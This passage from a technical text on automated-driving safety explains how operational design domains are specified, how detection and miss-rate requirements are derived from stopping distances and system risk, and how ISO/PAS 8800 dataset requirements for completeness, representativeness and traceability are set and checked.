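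### A short ODD for the intersection

The table gives a possible ODD for the intersection. The limits are only illustrative, and the last row is an example of the phrases people add in meetings.

| Statement | Where the value comes from | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Junction is a crossroads or T-junction | Map and vehicle position | Yes, if the map is up to date |
| Vehicle speed ≤ 50 km/h | Wheel sensors | Yes |
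| If the road is wet, vehicle speed ≤ 40 km/h | Wheel sensors and an estimate of wetness | Yes, but only as reliably as the car recognises a wet road |
| Rainfall ≤ 10 mm/h | Rain gauge or weather service | Yes, after people agree on the averaging period |
| Illuminance ≥ 5 lux | Light meter | Yes, after people agree where to measure |
| No snow on the road | Camera | Partly, since slush and patches need a rule |
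| Road users are motor vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians or wheelchair users | The perception function | Not independently |
| Visibility is good | No agreed source | No |

If the woman steps off the kerb in light rain, at 20 lux, while the car approaches at 30 km/h, the situation satisfies every statement except the last, which has no definite answer. A less obvious problem is that the car can check the row on road users only with the perception function, so an electric scooter passes the check if the network misclassifies it as a pedestrian. A person who tags recordings afterwards can avoid this mistake.

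The logic is easy to automate once the values are available. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates ODDs from YAML into formulas for Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The tool can check whether an ODD contradicts itself and, given a driving situation, whether that situation satisfies the ODD.

The example is a parking assistant that supports spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, except those that have a puddle or snow and also lie on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a snow-covered, 13-metre space on the shoulder of a curve, the solver Z3 finds no solution, so the space is outside the ODD. In speed tests with up to 5,000 situations and an ODD of 1,000 variables, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

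This kind of check cannot show whether the ODD matches what its writers intended. Because of the "and", the parking assistant may use a snow-covered space that is not on the shoulder or in the lane. The writers may have wanted that, or they may have meant "or", but neither version contains a contradiction.

If a measurement is missing, such as the surface condition, Z3 can treat the surface as dry and report that the formula has a solution. This shows only that the car *might* be within its ODD. A safer check searches for values that fit the measurements but violate the ODD. If there are none and the measurements are correct, the car is within its ODD.

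### How much detail to include

An ODD can always be more detailed. For example, Shakeri notes that some standards might include the type of asphalt because it affects handling, while others might omit it as too detailed.

The conditions to write down depend on which part of the system uses the description. A planner works with the objects the perception function outputs, so it needs the junction layout, the traffic rules and the kinds of road users, but not the colour of the asphalt. A camera function may need that colour, because a dark coat is harder to distinguish from dark, wet asphalt than from pale concrete. It also has to work under different lighting and with different textures, such as cobblestones or leaf shadows on the road.

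A simulation by Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri, in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, illustrates the benefit of defining an attribute more finely. They considered a lane-keeping system for speeds up to 130 km/h and took its minimum forward detection range, 150 metres, from the UN regulation on such systems. In a simulated village, a camera's detection range was 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres on an unlit night. Adding a laser scanner increased the night range to 193.4 metres.

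The resulting rule for the camera-only car is "The system shall not operate at nighttime up to speed of 130 km/h." This could mean a ban on all night driving or only on night driving at high speed. The regulation sets the required range according to speed, so 135 metres may be enough at a lower speed $v$. The developers could then write $\neg(\text{night} \wedge \text{speed} > v)$, which still allows night driving at speeds up to $v$.

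"Night" is also a coarse value. Eichenseer and colleagues simulated an unlit scene, but the camera might reach 150 metres on a well-lit road. If the developers specified illuminance in lux instead of "day" or "night", they could exclude dark roads and keep lit ones. They could also find out whether detection worsens gradually as the light fades or drops sharply at some level, and then record more images around that level.

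Specifying light levels in lux requires a light meter in every recording car and an agreement about where to measure. A meter on the roof may pick up light from a street lamp while a pedestrian stands in the shadow of a van.

Rain raises a similar problem with time. Suppose 2 mm falls in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry. The average rainfall is 2 mm/h over the hour, well below the limit in the table, but 24 mm/h over those five minutes, which violates the limit. Two teams with the same rain gauge could therefore tag the same recording differently. The planned scope of the 2025 British guide includes examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

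Contrast is harder still, because its value in the image depends on the coat, the background, the light and the camera together. It has no single value for a whole intersection. Even a good measurement may not predict detection well. *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, quotes an engineer who said that objective requirements for image sharpness are possible, but that the relationship between image quality and an algorithm's performance is "not at all linear".

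Finer detail is worth adding if it would change a decision, such as where the car may drive or what the team records next. By that test, illuminance belongs in the intersection's ODD. Contrast is probably better left to vary between recordings, and the team can check later that they include low-contrast pedestrians. Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations a dataset might have to cover.

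### Excluding unsafe regions or starting from data

Eichenseer and colleagues propose starting with the whole operational domain and removing what the vehicle cannot handle safely. Developers derive manoeuvre requirements from regulations, safety requirements and traffic rules, and turn them into sensing requirements. They then examine how the sensors perform under different conditions. If the sensors do not meet these requirements, the developers improve them or restrict the operational design domain (ODD), and repeat the process as needed.

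This approach has the advantage that every exclusion has a documented reason. But the developers can remove only conditions whose effect they have examined, so everything else stays in the ODD by default. The example also uses only one simulated range for each condition and sensor setup. A camera that can detect another vehicle 200 metres away may not be able to detect a pedestrian at that distance.

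Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from the opposite end, with recorded conditions that people consider part of the ODD. Each recording is a point $x_i$ whose coordinates are attribute values. Around each point they place a smooth bump, which has height 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance:

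$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{\sigma_{ik}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ runs over the attributes, and $\sigma_{ik}$ is the width of the bump along attribute $k$. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps that bridge the gaps between them, while isolated points get narrow ones. The bumps combine into a single *affinity*:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

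If two recordings each contribute 0.5 at some condition, its affinity is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A condition is in the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues use held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of similar new recordings, such as 10%. They can also supply points known to lie outside the ODD. If the affinity at any of these points is above a limit, the algorithm shrinks the bump that contributes most and repeats this until all of them are below the limit.

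The method was tested on artificial shapes and on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which the correct operational design domain (ODD) was already known. The vertical part of the system had 622,110 recorded states and the horizontal part had 385,925. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the ODD. But with the threshold set for 10% wrongful exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the vertical test conditions that were in the ODD and 46% of the horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

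The method did much better than the simplest alternative, a convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. In one test that excluded a region of the vertical ODD, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the held-out points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the bumps. When the method also received outside points from the region, its error rate fell to 0.55%.

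Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their operational design domain (ODD) reflects where data are dense, and that these conditions are not necessarily safe. If recording cars often drove in dangerous spray, the ODD would include it. They have also not tested the method on driving. The method describes conditions with numerical coordinates, and it is unclear what numerical distance should separate a roundabout from a T-junction.

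Deriving the ODD only from existing recordings creates a further problem for the Bosch proposal, in which the team is supposed to use the ODD to decide where to record. Such an ODD would exclude streets where nobody has driven, so the team would have no reason to drive there. Recorded data are more useful for checking a written ODD. If many recordings fall outside it, or large parts of it contain no recordings, the developers can investigate those recordings or gaps.

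Both methods also need a list of attributes before they start, which people still have to compile, usually from a standard and their own knowledge of the system. If the list omits spray from other vehicles, for example, spray will not be among the conditions to remove or the coordinates of the recorded points.

### How companies define their ODDs

For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues asked 13 practitioners how operating conditions are written down. Seven worked for suppliers in Sweden and the United States, and four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan. Of the remaining two, one worked for a Japanese research company and the other for the Swedish Transport Administration.

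They disagreed on the order of the steps. One described starting with a use case, exploring its context and deriving the ODD from that, while another described starting with an initial ODD, deriving use cases from it and adjusting both "back and forth" until they fit. Most regarded the ODD as a representation of a wider context, but two considered the ODD and the context to be the same thing.

The interviewees also had trouble with vague wording such as "in good weather conditions", which made descriptions from different teams hard to compare. All 13 complained that ODDs had no standard format. Because developers were uncertain about the context, they also started with an ODD that was too strict and extended it in small steps, which could prolong development and testing.

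Undocumented assumptions are more worrying for data collection. Developers often have to make assumptions about the context, such as that a measured quantity changes linearly, but interviewees reported that nobody recorded these as assumptions, so colleagues later could not distinguish them from facts. If a camera specialist at the example car's manufacturer assumed that street lamps always work and did not write this down, the recording team would have no reason to look for an intersection with broken lamps.

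The developers of the driving functions were the people most likely to know about such dependencies, but interviewees said these developers were often not involved enough in defining the context and the requirements. They therefore struggled to understand where their function was supposed to work, and the people writing the ODD lacked the developers' knowledge of what the technology could do.

Heyn and colleagues presented the problems to a focus group of four of the interviewees and reported those that a majority confirmed. This is good evidence that the problems exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. The interviews also predate ISO 34503 and OpenODD, so the complaint about formats is partly out of date. Engineers can still leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them, whatever the format. Terminology also remains a problem. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Volkswagen's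 Andreas Richter told an ASAM seminar in 2026 that the industry is not always clear about terms such as "ODD".

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies, in seven groups, between December 2021 and April 2022. The ODD came up in every group, and interviewees wanted a standard or process for defining it. The two studies have two authors in common and draw heavily on the Swedish car industry, so they are not fully independent. One interviewee described sorting camera data by the conditions in the ODD to find what was missing. Another would select more samples from conditions where the model performed poorly, such as night or snow, but found some required data, such as images with animals in them, hard to obtain.

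## Stating required behaviour in terms of objects and distances

The example car's ODD allows rain, pedestrians and speeds up to 50 km/h, but it contains no rule for what the car must do when a pedestrian steps into the road. Developers have to add such a rule. They can then use the car's speed, its brakes and the road surface to work out how far away the perception function must detect the pedestrian.

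### How far ahead the car must detect a pedestrian

Suppose the rule is that the car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its path. During the reaction time $t_r$ the car keeps its speed $v$, and then it brakes with a constant deceleration $a$. The stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 s travels 6.9 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road, it needs another 16.1 metres, for a total of 23 metres. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², braking takes 32.2 metres and the total is 39 metres. These inputs are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to measure its own.

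The road surface is an ODD attribute. When it changes from dry to slippery, the car has to detect the pedestrian 16 metres earlier, even if the two camera images look much the same. The short ODD for the intersection also limited the car to 40 km/h on wet roads. If a wet road allows braking at 3 m/s², this limit reduces the stopping distance from 39 to 26 metres.

Developers can also start from the detection range and calculate the speed. If the camera reliably detects pedestrians only up to 30 metres away on wet nights, the highest speed at which the car can still stop is

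$$v = -a\,t_r + \sqrt{a^2 t_r^2 + 2ad} = 12 \text{ m/s} \approx 43 \text{ km/h}$$

The required detection range is a little longer than the stopping distance. If the software needs five images to confirm a detection, this takes about 0.2 s at 25 images a second, and the car travels another 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. If the distance estimate can be wrong by a metre, developers have to add that too, so a stopping distance of 39 metres requires a detection range of 43 metres. This assumes that the reaction time of 0.5 s does not already include the 0.2 s for confirmation. The perception and braking teams need to agree on whether it does.

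The formula applies to somebody who is already in the car's path. If the woman steps off the kerb 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time, however good its detector is. To avoid hitting her, the car must slow down while she is still on the pavement, so developers also need a rule about people who might step into the road.

### From a distance to a measurable requirement

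"Detect pedestrians at 43 metres" is still too vague to test. A requirement without exceptions would be testable, but no network could meet it. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that intensive testing of current perception systems will always turn up violations of a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres with a longitudinal error of at most 1 metre. Developers therefore have to state how often the perception function may fail.

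For the example car on a wet road at 50 km/h, a fuller requirement might contain the following elements. All the values are illustrative.

| Element | Value | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | Pedestrians, including wheelchair users | The ODD |
| Range | Up to 43 m | Stopping distance, confirmation time and position error |
| Miss rate | At most 3% of images | The risk the manufacturer accepts |
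| Consecutive images | At most one miss in five, in 99% of sequences | What the tracking software can bridge |
| Position error | At most 1 m | What the planner can tolerate |
| False detections | At most one unnecessary braking per 10,000 km | The danger from following traffic |

No row refers to brightness values. With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall who is 43 metres away appears about 59 pixels tall in the image, and with half that focal length, about 30. If the manufacturer changes the camera, it has to repeat the tests but can keep the requirement.

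### SMIRK, a published braking system

SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for a simulated car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system's requirements and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The single top-level requirement is that the car must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

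The "if" concerns missed pedestrians, and the "only if" concerns "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something else. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can often prevent by braking, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

SMIRK uses radar to detect objects and calculates the time until the car would hit them. If that time is less than four seconds, a network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. Another network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of simple rules excludes impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

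Once the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision, the pedestrian recognition component has to meet these targets:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres;
- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres;
- at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres;
- in 99% of sequences of five images, recorded at ten images a second, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than 20% of the images, so at most one miss in five;
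- a position error of at most 50 centimetres within 80 metres;
- a processing speed of at least ten images a second.

The range of 80 metres fits the rest of the design. At SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in four seconds and, with the illustrative values for a dry road, needs 41 metres to stop. The network therefore has about 37 metres, or 18 images, to detect a stationary pedestrian before the car is too close to stop before reaching her. It can fail to detect her in a few of those images without causing a collision.

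The target for sequences is harder to meet than a 7% miss rate. If a network had an independent 7% chance of missing each image, only about 96% of the five-image sequences would contain at most one miss. To reach 99%, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3%.

Borg and colleagues adapted most of these targets from earlier work. They took the 93% from an example in AMLAS, a University of York guide to safety cases for machine learning, and checked that it suited SMIRK. The four-second threshold came from an older system, and they compared it with braking distances at different speeds. Adapting targets this way is reasonable for a demonstrator, but the manufacturer of a car for public roads would also need to show that missing 7% of pedestrian images is safe enough.

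SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small. It covers rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. It excludes the woman at the rainy intersection and anyone lying on the road.

### Checking detections against the requirement

To test the network, Borg and colleagues compare its boxes with the annotated ones, using the intersection over union (IoU):

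$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where the boxes overlap}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}$$

A detection counts as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. In one of their examples, the network draws a box around most of a pedestrian, but the IoU is only 0.3, so the detection counts as a false positive. The annotated box is much larger, probably because of a single visible pixel below the pedestrian's arm. Braking would be correct here, although the image counts as an error.

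The measure can also be too lenient. Under Borg and colleagues' definitions, a miss occurs only if the network draws no box at all. If the network overlooks the pedestrian but draws a box around a bush, the error counts as a false positive and does not increase the miss rate. Developers who adopt a limit such as 7% therefore also need to adopt a definition of a miss.

For these reasons, Borg and colleagues also test the whole car in the simulator. They use 38 scenarios, 25 with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes such as cones. They repeat the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values, and record whether the car hits the pedestrian and at what speed. These measures are closer to the original rule than any comparison of boxes.

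Whole-car tests also check how the components interact. Once SMIRK's anomaly detector has rejected an object, the object stays rejected. If the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one image, SMIRK will not brake for her, even if the network recognises her in every later image. A test that scored each image separately would count this as one error.

### Dividing the permitted risk

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a miss rate from the risk allowed for the whole system. Its example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, in which a network detects No Entry signs in camera images so that the system can warn the crew.

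An earlier safety assessment classed a faulty warning as a minor hazard and allowed an average rate of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Engineers divide this figure among the components using a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to a hazard. The probability that the sign detection component fails to confirm a sign must be at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation, or one in 5,000.

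The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If $p$ is the probability of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This stays within the limit as long as $p$ is no more than about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. At that value, the network misses one image in ten, but the component's probability of failure per operation is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the limit of one in 5,000. Pai also calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent test images to measure the miss rate precisely enough.

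But consecutive images of a sign are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Suppose one network misses 10% of images at random, while another misses every image of one sign in ten, perhaps because the sign is dirty. Both have a miss rate of 0.1. The second network fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

Pai answers that independence is an assumption for setting the requirements, and that developers must test the finished component with real, correlated sequences. This would expose the network that cannot recognise dirty signs, but it also requires much more testing. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below $2 \times 10^{-4}$, developers would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs, with no failures.

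The calculation also leaves out false positives, and Pai accepts that this makes the requirements too optimistic. In the aircraft, a pilot also watches for signs, so an automated car without an attentive driver would need a lower limit for the same kind of error.

Cars often have several sensors, which can reduce the burden on each. Werling and colleagues give an example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Zero misses do not prove that a sensor never fails, so Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is

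$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. This saving also depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this in the example because the sensors are a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. If something such as a parked van hid the pedestrian from all three in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be about ten times as high.

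Werling and colleagues developed their framework for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. They object that ISO/PAS 8800, an industry guide to AI safety in road vehicles that also covers datasets, can be applied only after developers have done the difficult step of deriving error rates for the AI component. Developers are supposed to derive these rates using ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but ISO 21448 is vague about how to get from an acceptable risk for the vehicle to a performance target for a component.

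This matters less if a driver is supervising. A lane-keeping system that fails once in 1,000 hours may be acceptable because the driver can correct the failure, and the manufacturer can demonstrate that rate in road tests. Without a supervising driver, the permitted failure rate is usually too low to demonstrate in road tests. Werling and colleagues instead collect data on hazardous scenarios and on how components perform in them, then simulate many random variants to estimate the remaining risk. They also examine which uncertainties affect the result most, so developers know what to improve.

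Three of the four authors work for BMW or for engineering firms, and they present their own framework as the remedy. But Pai's literature review supports the objection. Pai finds that earlier automotive papers justify particular performance targets but give little guidance on how to derive such targets from safety objectives. Pai's own method fills this gap for one kind of sign, one camera and one kind of error. A street with many kinds of road user would require many such calculations, which would not be independent.

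### Recording the reasons for a rule

The stopping-distance calculation started from the rule that the car must stop for a pedestrian in its path. German law also requires drivers to give way to anyone who foreseeably intends to use a pedestrian crossing. Developers have to decide what the car should treat as evidence of that intention.

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to document such decisions. It distinguishes *norm behaviour*, which law, society and ethics require in general, from *target behaviour*, which is required of the vehicle in a particular scenario. General expectations can conflict. For example, passengers may want the car to stop only to avoid a collision, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early. Developers resolve such conflicts for each scenario and record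 their assumptions.

They write the result as an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations, with rules that a program can apply. In simplified form, the rules for the pedestrian crossing are:

1. If the crossing's road markings and blue sign are present and the car is near, there is a valid crossing.
2. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, she intends to cross.
3. If she intends to cross, the car must stop.

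These rules determine much of what the perception function has to find: the markings, the sign, the pedestrian and her position relative to the crossing. The rules contain no distances. "Near" refers to zones in a grid around the car, so developers still need calculations like the one for stopping distance to convert it to metres.

Salem and colleagues applied the rules to two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian stands at the crossing and the car stops. In the other, she crosses the road between the car and the crossing. She is not in the zone that counts as near the crossing, so the program does not infer that she intends to cross. The car continues at its desired speed and hits her. The program had correctly confirmed that the rules were consistent.

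Because the assumption about position was written down, Salem and colleagues could trace the collision to it. They removed the condition about where the pedestrian stands, citing German court decisions that support the change. But under the new rule, any pedestrian in the scene counts as intending to cross, so the car would also stop for somebody waiting for a bus. A better rule might use the direction in which the pedestrian is moving or looking, which the perception function would then also have to detect.

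The demonstration covers only two scenarios, which the researchers chose themselves, and they acknowledge that large ontologies are hard to manage. Traceability is still plausibly useful, because if a court interprets the law differently, developers can find the rule that depends on the old interpretation, and then the perception requirements that depend on that rule.

### Intended, specified and implemented behaviour

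The simulated car follows its developers' rules when it hits the pedestrian beside the crossing. The developers intended it to avoid pedestrians, but no rule required it to stop for someone in her position, so detecting her perfectly would not have helped.

Werling and colleagues describe a similar gap for potholes. ISO 26262 covers deviations from the specified function. If the specification does not require the car to adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, engineers following the standard will not treat driving too fast over a pothole as a malfunction. Tests may not reveal the omission either. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that gaps in knowledge lead to incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete testing.

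Developers may also build a system that doesn't meet its specification. If SMIRK's network missed 12% of pedestrian images within 50 metres, it would violate its requirement, and a representative test set would probably show this. A network that missed 6% would meet the requirement, although nobody wants it to miss any pedestrians.

A car can behave correctly without a requirement. For example, a separate emergency brake might stop the car for the pedestrian beside the crossing. If no requirement covers that situation, a later software update could remove this protection without failing a test.

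Machine learning adds another difficulty, called *underspecification*. Many networks can fit the same training data and reach the same test score, yet respond differently to images that neither dataset represents. Details such as the random starting values of the weights can affect which of these networks training produces. The networks that miss one sign image in ten are a simple case, since their miss rates are equal but one of them is far more dangerous.

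SMIRK's training data allow this problem. Almost every image contains a pedestrian; only 1.75% are empty, and 0.23% contain a cylinder instead. A network could score well on such data by recognising people or by responding to any object on the road except a cylinder. On a real road, the second kind of network would brake for traffic cones. Borg and colleagues list the limited validity of negative examples from a simulator among their main lessons. They kept cubes and pyramids out of the training data and used them in the final tests, which can expose a network that responds to almost anything. But a network could pass these tests and still brake for a statue or a coat on a stand, which look much more like people than cubes and pyramids do.

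## Turning the conditions into dataset requirements and measuring coverage

A network that brakes for a coat on a stand has probably seen too few such objects in training. To correct this, a recording team needs to know which objects, places and conditions the images must contain. The team cannot work this out from a limit of one unnecessary braking per 10,000 km, because that limit concerns the car's behaviour. A dataset requirement specifies the needed content in a checkable form, such as "at least 200 sequences of pedestrians on wet roads at night".

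### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The main reference for such requirements is ISO/PAS 8800, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It appeared in December 2024 and applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It treats a dataset much as older standards treat software, as a product with requirements, a design and tests. The draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has a subclause for each step of the dataset lifecycle:

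- *requirements*: the team states what the dataset must contain;
- *design*: it decides which images will come from streets and which from a simulator, and what information to store with each;
- *implementation*: it records, cleans and annotates the images;
- *verification*: it checks the dataset against the requirements;
- *validation*: it finds out whether the dataset serves its purpose;
- *maintenance*: it updates the dataset as streets, cameras and requirements change.

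A dataset can pass verification and fail validation. For example, 200 sequences of pedestrians on wet roads at night meet the requirement even if they all come from one well-lit street, but a network trained on that street may fail in the next district.

The draft also has a subclause on safety analysis, in which developers look for weaknesses in the dataset that could lead to dangerous errors. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods for this. One of them, HAZOP, uses guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For "pedestrians at night", the team would ask what would happen if the dataset had no such pedestrians, too few of them, or wrong labels for them. The answers become new dataset requirements. The method depends on the experts involved, because they can only apply the guidewords to things they have thought of.

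Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm also list the nine dataset properties in the standard. For each property, the table gives an example of how a dataset for the intersection could lack it.

| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Annotators draw boxes that cut off the wheelchair |
| Completeness | No image shows a pedestrian at dusk in the rain |
| Correctness | Simulated rain falls but leaves the road dry |
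| Independence | Images of the same woman crossing are in both the training and test sets |
| Integrity | A software error attaches each annotation to the next image |
| Representativeness | A third of the pedestrians are wheelchair users, far more than in the city |
| Temporality | The recordings are older than the city's electric scooters |
| Traceability | Nobody knows which version of the dataset trained the network |
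| Verifiability | The requirement asks for "enough rain" |

### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it contains the required conditions and representative if they occur in the right proportions. Abbaspour and colleagues say a complete dataset covers the defined input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data, and has no gaps in its metadata. To judge representativeness, they look for an analysis of how the dataset's distribution differs from that of the intended ODD.

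The two properties can conflict. Suppose 5% of the example car's encounters with pedestrians happen at dusk in the rain, where its network misses 10% of pedestrian images, while it misses 2% in all other conditions. A representative test set would give an overall miss rate of

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 2.4\%$$

This meets a limit of 3%, although the network misses more than three times that share of images in the conditions in which the woman is crossing. A test set with equal numbers of both kinds of encounter would make the weakness easier to find, but the overall miss rate on it would be 6%, which is wrong for the city. Developers can avoid this conflict by measuring the miss rate in each condition separately and weighting the results as in the formula, with weights from the ODD distribution.

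Training sets and test sets also have different requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a network that detects road signs. One of the data requirements is an equal number of samples for every sign in the British regulations, so that the network can learn the rare ones. Hawkins adds that the data for the final verification should not be balanced in this way.

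Abbaspour and colleagues rated the documentation of three well-known public collections of driving recordings, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and found only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness in each. The publications describe varied data but set no explicit coverage targets. The ratings apply only to the documentation, so the images themselves may be more or less complete and representative than the ratings suggest.

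### Two requirements for the intersection

For the example car, a completeness requirement might be:

> For every permitted pair of values in the list, the test dataset contains at least *n* sequences of a pedestrian within 43 metres, each recorded at a different place. The list consists of light (day, dusk, night), road surface (dry, wet), rain (none, up to 10 mm/h), pedestrian (adult on foot, child on foot, wheelchair user) and distance (under 20 metres, 20 to 43 metres).

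A representativeness requirement might be:

> In the test set used to measure the overall miss rate, the share of each combination of light and road surface is within 2 percentage points of its share of pedestrian encounters in the city.

Each part has an origin that the team can record:

| Part of the requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| Light, road surface and rain up to 10 mm/h | The ODD |
| Wheelchair users | The road users listed in the ODD |
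| 43 metres | Stopping distance at 50 km/h on a slippery road, plus confirmation time and position error |
| Different places | The property of independence |
| Pairs of values | A compromise, because covering every combination costs more |
| Shares of encounters | The ODD distribution, estimated from weather records and traffic counts |
| 2 percentage points | The error the team accepts in the overall miss rate |

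The number *n* depends on how precisely the team wants to measure the miss rate in each condition.

Both requirements describe the conditions in the images, a detail that is easy to omit. Abbaspour and colleagues give three sample requirements to demonstrate test methods. A real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames, the training and validation sets for one task must have at least 10,000 images, all annotated, and annotated pedestrians must be at most 70% hidden. A program can check all three, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty car park would satisfy the size requirement. In their worked example, reviewers have to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, which is much harder than counting them.

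Under the 70% limit, a dataset can pass without any pedestrian who is 80% hidden, and an image of such a pedestrian counts as a failure. The limit may be sensible if annotators cannot reliably mark hidden people. But the example car's ODD does not exclude a child mostly hidden behind a parked van, so the developers would have to cover that case in some other way.

### Tracing in both directions

ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability between dataset requirements and the safety requirements for the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this traceability should work in both directions. The paper's example is a module that determines whether a car is inside its ODD. One of the module's safety requirements is that accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural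 areas and between dry and wet roads. Testing this requires a dataset with recordings from all of these conditions, each labelled with the conditions it was made in, so the safety requirement leads directly to a dataset requirement.

At the intersection, tracing downwards helps when a rule changes. If the manufacturer limits the car to 40 km/h on wet roads, the required detection range falls from 43 to about 30 metres, and the team can find and revise every dataset requirement that depends on the 43 metres. The team can also trace upwards from a surprising recording. If a clip shows an electric scooter and nobody can link it to an entry in the ODD, the developers have to decide whether to add scooters to the ODD or exclude streets where people ride them.

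*Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026), a short paper about a doctoral project, formally describes the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the vehicle's movement, the possible movements of others around it, and the environment, such as a minimum illumination of 500 lux. Logical constraints remove impossible combinations. A *support function* assigns to each scenario $s$ the set of recordings $D(s)$ that show it.

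Rabe defines three properties in words. With $N$ recordings in total, they can be written as

$$\text{completeness:} \quad |D(s)| \ge 1 \text{ for every } s$$
$$\text{sufficient support:} \quad |D(s)| \ge n_s \text{ for every } s$$
$$\text{support distribution:} \quad |D(s)|/N \approx p(s) \text{ for every } s$$

Here $n_s$ is the minimum number of recordings for a scenario and $p(s)$ is its frequency in the ODD. The formulas give the size of a dataset that combines these properties. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user and the team wants 200 such recordings, a dataset that matches the frequencies in the ODD needs 200,000 recordings. Separate datasets for training, for tests of particular conditions and for the overall miss rate would be much smaller.

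In the last step of Rabe's process, the team adds recordings for scenarios with too little support and removes recordings that it doesn't need to represent the ODD. Removing recordings saves computing time, but it could also delete the scooter clip, which is evidence that the description is missing something. A team could avoid this by reviewing unmatched recordings before removing them. Rabe plans to test the method on KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes, but there is no evidence yet that it preserves a network's performance.

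### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Hawkins sets a demanding target for completeness. The road-sign network has to perform well across six features, each with a few levels: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how damaged it is. The dataset must contain samples of "each viable combination". Without exclusions, that is

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

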